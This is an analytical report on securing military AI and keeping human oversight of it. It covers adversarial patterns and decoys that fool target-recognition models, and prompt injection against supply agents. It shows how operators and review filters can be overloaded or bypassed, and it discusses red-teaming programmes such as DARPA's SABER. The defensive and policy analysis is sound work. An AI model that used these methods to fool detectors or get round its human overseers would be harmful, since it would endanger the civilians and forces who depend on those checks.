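Engineers can shrink a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, removing weights that contribute little, or training a smaller network. Storing five million weights in 8 bits each instead of 32 reduces their size from 20 megabytes to five. The rounding slightly changes the model's scores. The model will probably still detect a tank that fills the picture, but it may miss a distant one whose score was just above the detection threshold.

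Rounding can weaken or strengthen an attack. Suppose the chip rounds a value inside the network to the nearest tenth. If a hostile pattern raises the value from 0.51 to 0.54, the change disappears because both numbers round to 0.5. If the pattern raises it from 0.54 to 0.56, the numbers round to 0.5 and 0.6, which makes the change five times as large.

The field tests don't show which effect is more common. Hartnett and colleagues left out models designed for edge devices. The CHAI results allow only a rough comparison between a larger and a smaller model, and they are mixed. InternVL2.5, the smaller model, made more mistakes than GPT-4o when no sign was present, but signs influenced it less. In the landing task, a sign raised its error rate by 30 percentage points, compared with 71 for GPT-4o. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o follows signs more often because it reads them better, and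 poor reading would be a drawback in a military robot. The two models also had different training, so size may not explain the difference.

Small models often take smaller pictures as input too. Resizing a picture could accidentally disrupt a pattern designed to fool the model, as it did in the desert researchers' digital example, but it also removes detail that the model needs to recognise distant vehicles. A buyer should therefore test the version that will fly, since results for the full-sized model may not apply to it.

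### An analyst's desk and a drone's final approach

If a model misses a tank in a satellite image, an analyst can check yesterday's image, a radar image or intercepted radio messages, and may catch the mistake before anyone acts on it. These checks take time, which armies don't always allow. Arif (2025), writing for The Forge, a site run by Australia's Department of Defence, warns that commanders who act on corrupted sensor data could escalate a conflict without meaning to.

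A drone that flies at 30 metres per second and first recognises its target from 500 metres away has about 17 seconds until impact. If it has lost its link, nobody can compare its picture with another source. It may also see a printed pattern at close range, where the simulated decals of Shrestha and colleagues worked best. Their printed decals succeeded in only one frame, taken at the closest distance, which was shorter than any they simulated.

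A pattern on a vehicle's roof could therefore fail against a reconnaissance drone high above but affect an attack drone in its last second of flight. By then, the drone's momentum may carry it into the vehicle anyway. If the drone approaches from the side, its camera may hardly see the roof.

The consequences also depend on the type of mistake. If camouflage hides a tank, the tank survives and the attacker may lose a drone, but people may die if the model mistakes a civilian car for a military vehicle. In one CHAI test, a false label on a civilian car led the model to identify it as a police car. A person might have made the same mistake, but with time could have looked for other signs that it was a police car.

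### Remedies and their limits

Arif recommends using different types of sensor, so that one deception doesn't disable the whole system. Suppose a drone's camera and heat sensor each recognise a real tank 90% of the time and mistake a decoy for a tank 30% of the time. If their errors are independent and the drone attacks only when both agree, it will attack 9% of the decoys it examines instead of 30%, but only 81% of the real tanks instead of 90%. An enemy can make the errors less independent by putting a heater inside the decoy. A second sensor also adds cost and weight, and Kunertova notes that the trend towards cheaper weapons makes extra protection harder to fit.

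Developers can also train the model on hostile examples. They look for the weights w that solve:

minimise over w the average of [ maximum over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

For every training picture, the software finds a harmful change, then adjusts the weights to resist it. If finding each change takes ten rounds of calculation, training may take roughly ten times as long. This training may also make the model less accurate on ordinary pictures. It mainly protects against the kinds of change used in training, so a model that resists faint noise may still fail on a bright printed pattern. Woo and Lee suggest training with patterns on and around vehicles, and checking whether detections stay consistent from one video frame to the next, but they didn't test either defence.

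Another option is to search each picture for suspicious patterns and remove them. Shrestha and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that this would be harder with their decals, because a pattern designed to be printed and seen from a distance has less of the sharp detail that some filters look for.

A system can also refuse to act when it is uncertain. In the successful attacks that Shrestha and colleagues show for one detector, the scores that remained were between 0.42 and 0.49, just below the detection threshold. Before the attack, they were between 0.57 and 0.90. A drone that marked scores between 0.4 and 0.5 as "possible vehicle" would have caught those cases, but it would also have raised more false alarms. It wouldn't catch a good decoy, which may score as highly as a real tank.

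A reconnaissance drone can send an unclear image to a person, but an attack drone without a communications link must either break off or continue. If it is designed to break off when uncertain, an enemy can stop it just by lowering its confidence score. That risk seems acceptable near civilians, but a commander who needs to stop an armoured column may be less willing to accept it.

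## How much can people still oversee during an operation?

A person can check every action of a system that makes a few decisions an hour, but not those of 20 vehicles that each make a decision every two minutes. This matters for security because the operator is often the last safeguard against manipulated outputs. An enemy can also attack this safeguard by overloading the operator, jamming the communications link, or giving the operator the same false information as the software.

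### What an operator needs to catch a false result

To stop a manipulated output, an operator needs time to examine it, information the enemy hasn't also falsified, the authority to reject it, and a working link to the system. A maintainer who receives a false gearbox forecast usually has all four.

Suppose the operator of an armed vehicle has each of these four things 90% of the time. If they are independent, the operator has all of them together only 66% of the time:

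0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

A third of manipulated outputs would then get through even if the operator made no mistakes. In a real attack, the shortages would probably occur together, because jamming can cut off the video and the controls at the same time.

An operator can lack authority in practice even when the rules grant it. The Cipher Brief's *Agentic AI and the “Human-in-the-Loop” Luxury in Modern Defense*, an opinion column, warns that punishing a commander who ignored an AI system and then lost would teach others to follow such systems blindly. An operator who must justify every refusal but no approvals faces similar pressure to go along with the system.

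### Approval, supervision and limits set beforehand

Human control takes three main forms, which have different weaknesses.

| Form of control | If the person does nothing | How an enemy could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The system waits | Flood the operator with requests, or jam the link to block every action |
| Supervision with power to intervene | The system acts | Distract the operator, or make a harmful action look normal |
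| Limits set beforehand | The system acts within the limits | Place a false target inside the limits, or wait for the situation to change |

Just Security roughly matches human approval (human in the loop) to the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons, and human supervision (human on the loop) to its category of operator-supervised autonomous weapons. When nobody supervises an autonomous weapon, the limits set for it are the only control.

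If the operator is distracted, an action that needs approval waits, but a supervised one goes ahead. Supervision therefore works only if someone notices the problem and reacts before the system finishes. A daily check, which Army Cyber Command has described for its agents, would come too late for a strike.

### One operator and 20 vehicles

Imagine one operator in charge of 20 vehicles, each of which needs a decision every two minutes:

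120 seconds ÷ 20 vehicles = 6 seconds per decision

With 600 requests an hour, the operator has six seconds to find the vehicle on the map, look at its camera picture and answer before the next request is due.

If ten requests arrive each minute and a proper check takes 15 seconds, the operator can complete only four checks a minute. After an hour, 360 requests are waiting, and a new one would wait 90 minutes. The operator will more likely keep up by checking less and start approving requests out of habit.

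Even these figures are optimistic, because requests don't arrive evenly. If five vehicles reach a village together, the last one waits 75 seconds for a proper answer. An enemy could cause such a rush by moving decoys in front of many vehicles at once, then send a real threat while the operator is busy.

At 15 seconds per check, one operator working without a break could handle at most eight vehicles, so 20 vehicles would need at least three operators. That removes much of the staff savings that make such vehicles attractive. Designers may therefore prefer to have software decide which requests a person sees.

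### What a filter may hide

If a filter sends the operator only one in ten of the 600 requests that arrive each hour, the operator has a full minute for each. But the software then makes 540 decisions an hour that nobody checks, and the operator's safety depends on how the filter picks the 60 requests to send.

An obvious method is to send the operator the cases with the lowest confidence scores. This should catch many ordinary mistakes, such as those caused by blurred pictures. It works much less well against deception, because a good decoy produces a high confidence score, so the operator doesn't see the case. Kunertova makes the related point that decision-support tools highlight some of a commander's options and obscure others.

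The operator could also check a random sample of the hidden decisions. Suppose an enemy has manipulated 12 of the 540, and the operator reviews one in 20, or 27 an hour. The chance of finding at least one manipulated decision is:

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

The extra work would cut the average time per review from 60 seconds to about 41. The vehicles may already have acted on the sampled decisions, so this method is better at revealing a campaign of deception than at stopping its first attack.

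Filtering by consequence seems safer than filtering by confidence. If one decision in 50 involves firing a weapon, the operator could see all 12 requests to fire in an hour and have an average of five minutes for each. An enemy couldn't hide a request to fire from the operator by raising the software's confidence. The operator would still miss less dramatic errors, such as a route that leads a vehicle into an ambush.

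### Why people accept a machine's wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead an operator to follow wrong advice, or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable.

Trusting an accurate machine is often sensible. Suppose software correctly identifies vehicles as friendly or hostile 95% of the time, an operator does so 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 23% of cases, and the software will be right in 83% of those disagreements, so an operator who always defers to it will be right more often than one who never does.

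Now suppose an enemy introduces decoys that cut the software's accuracy to 40% but leave the operator's unchanged. The operator is now right in 86% of the disagreements, so deferring to the software has become a serious mistake. The rise in disagreements, from 23% of cases to 56%, is one clue, but the operator can notice it only by judging cases before seeing the software's answers, which takes time.

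A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An enemy might therefore gain most by saving a deception for a system that operators have learned to trust.

### Aircraft identification in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom respond to such advice. Participants had to decide from features such as the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten test rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds for each aircraft and couldn't see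 all of it clearly.

In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right, whether it came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether the source had completed extensive testing or was still being tested. Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice.

People with a moderate AI background were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. With other factors held constant, they had a 25% chance of doing so, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge can make people overconfident in AI, while more knowledge helps them judge its limits. The 16% figure probably depends on fairly few people, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

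Participants' confidence in their own ability also affected how often they changed their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong did so more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right.

The advice was sometimes correct, so changing an answer wasn't always an error. These percentages measure how much people relied on the advice, and only partly how often it misled them.

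### West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI's advice was wrong on the easier aircraft, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%. The paper's lower figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including rounds where the advice was right.

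The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had completed extensive testing, while this made almost no difference to the public group. This is encouraging because an operator should care whether a system has passed its tests. Military education may explain the result, but the experiment can't show this because the cadets also knew more about AI and took part three years after the public did, when AI tools were much more common.

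The paper counts about 44% of the cadets' rounds and 45% of the public's as rejections of correct advice, which probably exaggerates people's distrust. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine test conditions included AI advice, which implies about 524 rounds with AI advice. The paper counts 516, so its total seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

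Neither experiment reproduces the work of the operator with 20 vehicles. Participants judged one aircraft at a time and had more than six seconds. No enemy chose the errors, and nobody's life depended on the answer. The design also couldn't measure failures to act when no warning appears, which is the error that a filter could cause.

The AI adviser in these tests gave only a short recommendation. A language model could add a fluent explanation, which might help an operator find a mistake but might also make a false answer more convincing. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that some explanations increase misplaced trust and that the best designs encourage people to check the answer independently.

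An organisation's rules can also produce the same errors, even if its operators have no bias. Kahn and colleagues believe that early reports of Lavender reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had accepted.

### The Patriot shootings and Flight 655

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence units shot down two friendly aircraft in separate incidents, killing both crew members of a British Tornado and the pilot of a U.S. Navy F/A-18. Patriot uses radar and software to track incoming aircraft and missiles, then fires interceptors at those it classifies as threats.

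Horowitz and Kahn attribute the deaths partly to failures in Patriot's automated tracking and in its "identification friend or foe" system, which is meant to distinguish friendly aircraft from threats. They describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. People were supervising the system, but their organisation's established practice favoured the automatic settings and made it normal to accept the system's output.

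No enemy had to deceive the software in either case. An enemy who could make a friendly aircraft look like a missile might get an air defence system to shoot the aircraft down, and the same habits would make the operators less likely to stop the system from firing.

People can also reject a machine's correct output. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own judgment. Training operators simply to distrust machines might have helped in 2003, but it could make a disaster like this more likely.

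### Are people the weakest part?

In a study for the Atlantic Council, Kunertova asked experts which parts of military AI are most vulnerable. They ranked people first, then data and algorithms, and computing power last. The reasons for ranking people first include cognitive bias, personalised phishing, and social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving away information or access. People may also lose skills as they hand more tasks to machines.

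This ranking comes from interviews and a closed workshop, so it reflects expert opinion rather than how often attacks succeed. It is still plausible, because an enemy who tricks an operator into revealing a password may be able to approve actions without fooling any software.

But removing the operator would still leave developers, maintainers and the commander who sets the limits, all of whom can fall for the same tricks. The operator may also be the only person able to notice that a convincing tank is a wooden decoy. Protecting the operator's account and reducing their workload therefore makes more sense than treating the ranking as an argument for full autonomy.

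The loss of skills is harder to prevent. Someone who approves hundreds of identifications a day may get little practice at making one alone, and won't be much help when the software fails. Regular exercises without the software would help, though they would take time from other training.

### What does "appropriate levels of human judgment" mean?

U.S. Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. As part of this, the Department of Defense requires operators to have training, controls they can readily understand, clear feedback on the weapon's status, and procedures for turning its functions on and off. For weapons that need senior approval, officials must check the design before development and, before fielding, see evidence that people can exercise this judgment.

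But the directive's glossary doesn't define "appropriate levels". The directive sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of weapons per operator, and it doesn't require a person to approve every strike. It also doesn't prohibit the development of any particular weapon system, as Breaking Defense reported when the directive came out.

Giving an operator six seconds per decision could therefore satisfy or violate the directive, depending on how officials interpret it. The strongest argument that it violates the directive would rest on the definition of an operator-supervised weapon, which must let the operator intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If tests showed that operators supervising 20 vehicles usually intervened too late, the system would hardly meet that definition. But officials would still have to decide how much damage is unacceptable.

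The directive is more precise about what counts as a human choice of target. If an operator selects a particular formation of enemy tanks, a weapon that attacks only that formation is semi-autonomous. Selecting a model of tank is too general, so a weapon ordered to attack any tank of that model in a valley would be choosing its own targets and would normally need senior approval.

Flexible wording is defensible because a gun that shoots down missiles and a drone that hunts vehicles for hours need different kinds of control, and one fixed rule would probably suit neither. Human Rights Watch argues that the 2023 revision missed a chance to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 version. That criticism seems fair because the department could have set different minimum standards for different uses. The Cove, an Australian Army site, adds that Australia's coalition partners use three different policy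 formulas, so allies in one operation may not mean the same thing by human control.

Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft bill that tries to make the requirement clearer. The bill, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June 2026, would require weapons to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control. Operators would need enough data to monitor the weapon, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. These records could help investigators distinguish an enemy's deception from an operator's mistake. Liang doesn't list a minimum time per decision among the requirements, and the House version leaves more to the Pentagon.

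The directive may change first. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders yearly reviews after the update that was due in September. Small Wars Journal (2026) speculated that the update might relax the requirement for non-lethal or lower-risk systems.

### Limits fixed in advance or approval of each strike?

A commander who sets limits before a mission can decide calmly, with legal advice and good intelligence, and the limits still work if the communications link fails. Tight limits can greatly reduce the risk of mistaken attacks. Suppose a weapon may attack military trucks in an area that 30 civilian vehicles cross every hour, and it has an independent 1% chance of mistaking each one for a target. In ten minutes, about five civilian vehicles will pass, and the chance of at least one mistake is about 5%. In two hours, 60 will pass, and the chance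 rises to about 45%.

An enemy can undermine some limits more easily than others. The weapon can enforce a time limit with its own clock. An area limit depends on navigation signals that an enemy might falsify, and a limit on target type depends on recognition software that a decoy might fool. A commander who isn't sure the software is reliable should therefore shorten the mission instead of relying on a long list of permitted targets.

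The main argument for having a person approve each strike is that limits written beforehand cannot cover everything. An ambulance may stop beside the target, or soldiers may try to surrender. A person who looks just before the strike can respond to such events, but only with a clear picture and enough time, and six seconds may not be enough to notice the ambulance.

Slow approval can also get people killed. A missile that flies at 300 metres per second reaches a base 50 seconds after a radar detects it 15 kilometres away. If six missiles arrive together and one operator needs ten seconds to approve each interception, the last approval comes ten seconds after impact. This gives an enemy who knows about the delay a good reason to fire several missiles at once. Kunertova recommends that NATO delegate authority in advance for situations with so little time, partly to avoid paralysis.

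The Patriot shootings show the danger of applying that advice too broadly, because friendly aircraft may share the sky with incoming missiles. Automatic fire is easiest to justify when the permitted targets are fast missiles on course for the base, the permission is brief and someone can still stop the system. An attack on a parked truck can usually wait for a person to check the target, so a force should require human approval as well as limits. If it doesn't have enough operators to check targets properly, it should send out fewer armed vehicles rather than count a six-second click as approval.

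## How are these systems tested and approved before use?

Before a military system goes onto a network, an official has to decide whether its security risk is acceptable. This is easiest for software that changes little after approval, such as a forecasting tool. It is harder for an agent, which can gain new capabilities within hours, or a drone, which may fly where nobody can check it.

### The steps of an authorisation to operate

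For the gearbox forecasting tool, the usual U.S. process for an authorisation to operate (ATO) would run roughly like this:

1. The tool's owner decides which servers, databases and data feeds belong to the system, and rates the harm if someone stole the data, changed it or cut off access.
2. The owner picks security controls to match, such as encryption, restricted accounts and activity logs.
3. Engineers build in those controls.
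4. An assessor checks the controls, scans the code for known flaws and lists what is missing.
5. The authorising official weighs the remaining flaws against the need for the tool, then approves it, approves it with conditions or refuses.
6. The owner monitors the system and reports important changes, which can send it back to an earlier step.

An approval has traditionally lasted up to three years. In September 2025, the Pentagon announced a successor process with more automation and continuous monitoring, but an official still has to accept the risk.

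An authorization to operate (ATO) deals only with security, so it doesn't show that a predictive tool's forecasts are accurate. A weapon must also pass the tests and reviews in DoD Directive 3000.09.

### What can change after approval

The forecasting tool takes the same kinds of readings every day and produces the same kind of number. If its owner retrains it on new records, the assessor can rerun old cases and compare the new forecasts with the old ones.

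The supply agent is harder to assess because its developer may later replace the language model, add a tool or widen a permission. An agent with five tools has ten possible pairs of tools, and a sixth tool adds five more. One of those new pairs might connect suppliers' emails to the payment system, a combination the assessor never tested.

Replacing the model also makes earlier attack tests less useful. To show with 95% confidence that a given kind of attack succeeds less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 independent attempts without a success, because an attack with a 1% success rate would fail 299 times in a row only about 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹). The tester would have to repeat those attempts on the next model. Software can rerun known attacks overnight, but skilled people need longer to invent new ones, and Nasr and colleagues found that new attacks beat most of the defences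 they tested.

The number of agents is another obstacle. Spending an hour reviewing each of the roughly 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil would take 50 people a year. Realistically, officials can only approve the platform and set limits that apply to every agent on it. That seems reasonable while the agents draft documents, but connecting them to a supply or payment system should require a new approval.

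The last step is difficult with a drone because monitoring and attestation both need a communications link. The official therefore has to decide before launch how long the drone may operate unmonitored and unverified, and which checks it must pass before it rejoins the network.

### The Army's "very high risk" prototype

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is a U.S. Army system that combines data from soldiers, sensors and vehicles for commanders. *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (U.S. Army, 2025) describes a $99.6 million agreement, announced in July 2025, that gave a team led by the defence company Anduril 11 months to build a prototype for the 4th Infantry Division. The design lets the Army add AI tools from many companies on top of a shared data layer.

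Seven weeks after the announcement, Gabriele Chiulli, the official responsible for authorising the prototype, signed an internal memo. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," he wrote, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, a Reuters report. Any authorised user could access every application and all the data, regardless of their clearance or job, and the system kept no log of what they did.

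The platform also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code. Three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment, though some may have been minor. Pomerleau reported in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that Chiulli judged an enemy could probably gain lasting access without detection, and blamed what looked like "a rush to get capabilities into the system".

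Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Its partner, Palantir, said no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform, which doesn't contradict the memo's findings about other companies' applications. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, who supervised Chiulli, described the memo as part of sorting and fixing security flaws. He said most problems took days or weeks to fix and one application still needed work, according to the Particle.news summary *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*.

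Those assurances come from the Army and its contractors. Still, Garciga has a point that an authorising official's job is to find flaws in a prototype. The memo would be more worrying if Chiulli had written it after the system had reached the whole Army.

### NGC2 in 2026

In June 2026, the Army chose Anduril to lead NGC2's common data layer and said the programme was moving "from prototyping to delivery" (U.S. Army, *Army and industry align on common data baseline*, 2026). DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* links the decision to a ten-year Anduril contract worth up to $20 billion. Lockheed Martin, which had tested a parallel system with the 25th Infantry Division, will now help that division adopt Anduril's layer. Sharing one layer should make it easier for the divisions to exchange data, but a flaw in it could affect both.

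That summer, the 4th Infantry Division used NGC2 in a simulated battle in the Mojave Desert. By then it contained more than 40 applications. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* reports that each one undergoes code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers can use it. During recent testing, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour by one application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. These controls are a clear improvement, since the platform previously didn't log its users.

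Some soldiers temporarily lost parts of the system because of connection problems, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup. An earlier version had made troops type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders had the vendors replace this with a single login and further checks in the background. The change makes sense, since soldiers will look for ways around a rule they can't follow, but a captured tablet may now stay usable unless those checks detect that someone else is using it. Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, called the system "ready but not done". The Army has asked for $4 billion to continue the work in fiscal 2027.

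A disloyal soldier with an ordinary account, or a spy with a stolen password, could have read everything on the 2025 prototype without poisoning a model or printing a pattern to fool it. If the platform had offered 40 applications and each soldier had needed four, proper access limits would have cut the number exposed by one stolen account by 90%. An agent on the platform could have made things worse, because anyone who hijacked it with a hidden instruction might have gained the same unrestricted access. These weaknesses support Kunertova's view that military AI mostly inherits existing cyber risks, so passwords, permissions and logs deserve attention before any specialised AI defence.

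### What the current rules require

The Department of War (2026) issued its AI strategy on 9 January. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wants the newest commercial models available to the force within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. He also told officials to accept one another's authorizations to operate (ATOs) more quickly. This avoids duplicate work, but approving a model for drafting memos does little to show whether it can safely order parts.

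Hegseth also ordered officials to eliminate "blockers" affecting ATOs, testing and other areas, and created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treats such barriers as operational risks. The strategy leaves room for officials to remove a barrier either by hiring more testers or by skipping a test.

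Three weeks earlier, the U.S. Congress had passed more specific security requirements in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) required the Pentagon to develop and implement a department-wide AI cybersecurity policy within 180 days, by mid-June. The policy must cover prompt injection, tampering and model theft, and set standards for testing and monitoring. A report to Congress on gaps in existing protections was due on 31 August.

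The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) calls for a security framework for contractors that has the strictest protections for the most capable systems and expressly includes model weights and training data. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) explains how other sections address the approval process. The Pentagon must set deadlines for officials who handle authorizations to operate (ATOs) for cloud software, create a team to develop a framework for assessing AI models, and set up isolated environments for experiments. It also can't eliminate certain red teams without first giving Congress a specified certification.

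| Source of the rule | Agents | Devices an enemy might capture | Use without a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 strategy | Orders faster development, but sets no limits on permissions | Promises computing power "to the edge", but no protection against capture | No requirement |
| Section 1512 | Covers prompt injection and jailbreaks, but not an agent's permissions | Covers tampering and the copying of models | No requirement |
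| Section 1513 | Covers insider threats and contractors' security | Covers stolen weights, tampering and counterfeit parts | No requirement, and expects continuous monitoring |

Neither section mentions agents by name. A policy could meet the "prompt injection" requirement by filtering incoming text and still let an agent cancel orders without asking anyone. The Five Eyes guidance deals with permissions much more directly, but it is not binding. Lost contact gets the least attention, and Directive 3000.09 addresses it only for weapons.

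The Pentagon's chief information officer also published a guide in July 2025 on adapting the ordinary cybersecurity process to AI. Adapting the existing process avoids the need for a separate approval system for every new technology. Congress took a similar approach in Section 1513, which requires the Pentagon to build on existing frameworks. However, adapting the ordinary process also keeps its assumption that someone can monitor the system after approval.

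Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, a directive on "dependable" AI, in November 2024. It covers ethics, safety and security across a system's whole life, and makes named senior officers responsible for oversight. It applies to both forecasting tools and autonomous vehicles. This accountability helps when nobody is sure which of several changes made an agent dangerous. But the directive appeared just before the term "agentic AI" became common, so its general duties probably need more detailed rules about tools and permissions to be much use to someone approving an agent.

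### SABER's attacks on battlefield AI

An assessor can find a missing password with a checklist, but someone has to try fooling a robot to find out whether an enemy could. In 2025, DARPA started a programme to build a team that would do this kind of testing. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* explains that researchers had mostly tested attacks under controlled conditions, so the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

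The programme's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, said there was no well-developed way to assess AI systems already in the field. DARPA reported that he was particularly concerned that an enemy might combine several kinds of attack. For example, a hacker might disable a vehicle's heat sensor so that a decoy needs to fool only the camera. Testers who examined the two weaknesses separately might rate each as minor.

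DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists test targets including a ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. The red team must consider effects on several sensors. It will also receive different amounts of information about each target, which should show how much easier an attack becomes after an enemy captures a device or steals its design.

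DARPA has published the programme's aims and answers to bidders' questions, but no results from these tests appear to be public. DARPA may have good reason to keep them secret, since a list of successful attacks would help an enemy. But without the results, outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon has fixed any flaws the tests found.

SABER focuses on autonomous ground and air systems that the military could deploy within one to three years, according to DARPA. It does not cover the office agents on GenAI.mil, which need to be tested by attackers who write deceptive emails and log entries. SABER's methods might still work for those agents, especially the practice of giving testers several levels of knowledge about the system.

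### What can the supplier change?

A product's maker may still control it after it receives an authorization to operate (ATO). The company that hosts a language model can change it, stop it from doing certain tasks or end the service. An air force that runs a forecasting formula on its own server can keep using it after the maker goes out of business. A drone also keeps its model if the supplier leaves, but the model stops getting fixes and retains any refusals the supplier trained into it.

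These issues went to court in 2026. Anthropic was the first company to put a frontier model on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon demanded that the company permit "all lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

In March, Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its products removed from military systems within 180 days. *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) notes that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

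The Pentagon argues that a military can't rely on software whose maker decides which missions it will support. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said on CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But Anthropic said in a court filing that it had agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic also argues that the Pentagon was punishing it for its public statements about AI safety.

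Two courts reached different results because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation. The law behind it requires a risk of sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", which she found didn't describe a company openly enforcing its contract terms. She also found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's free speech rights. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she described the government's supporting record as "slim".

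In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The second law also covers "any person" who may "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

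Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to reconsider. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court still hadn't decided whether to take the case, though Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it probably would. For now, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude under the second law.

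The majority's focus on what a supplier can do makes some operational sense, because a commander loses a tool if a model refuses a task mid-operation, whether out of principle or malice. But a declared limit is much easier to handle than hidden sabotage, because testers can try the forbidden tasks beforehand and planners can arrange an alternative. The majority accepted the Pentagon's argument that reviewing Claude's uses system by system would be too slow and uncertain.

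The same reasoning could apply to almost any software company. National Law Review points out that a supplier that can send updates, or cut off a customer who doesn't pay, might meet the court's definition. Other AI companies set limits too. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts don't allow its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

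Removing one supplier leaves the Pentagon dependent on the others. Using several suppliers, as GenAI.mil already does, would help, provided someone tests each agent with its backup model before an emergency. Otherwise, a supply agent that safely handled emails containing hostile instructions with one model might follow those instructions after switching to another.

### When is waiting worse?

Slow approval also creates security risks. A known flaw stays open while officials review the fix, and an old language model may resist prompt injection less well than its replacement. Soldiers may also have to fight with worse equipment. In Anduril's account of an NGC2 exercise, one artillery team struggled with delays on the older system while another fired digitally within seconds. Anduril is advertising its own product, but the possible advantage is too large to ignore.

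Congress recognised the problem in Section 1513, which requires the Pentagon to weigh slower development against better security. Ellis argued that dismantling a finished NGC2 to scan it would "take forever", so the Army's cyber teams scan new software as they add it. This way of saving time is easy to defend because it keeps the checks and does them earlier.

The case for skipping checks is weaker. If Garciga is right that most of the 2025 flaws took only days or weeks to fix, security work took up little of the prototype's 11 months. Leaving the flaws in place could have done far more harm than the delay once soldiers depended on the system.

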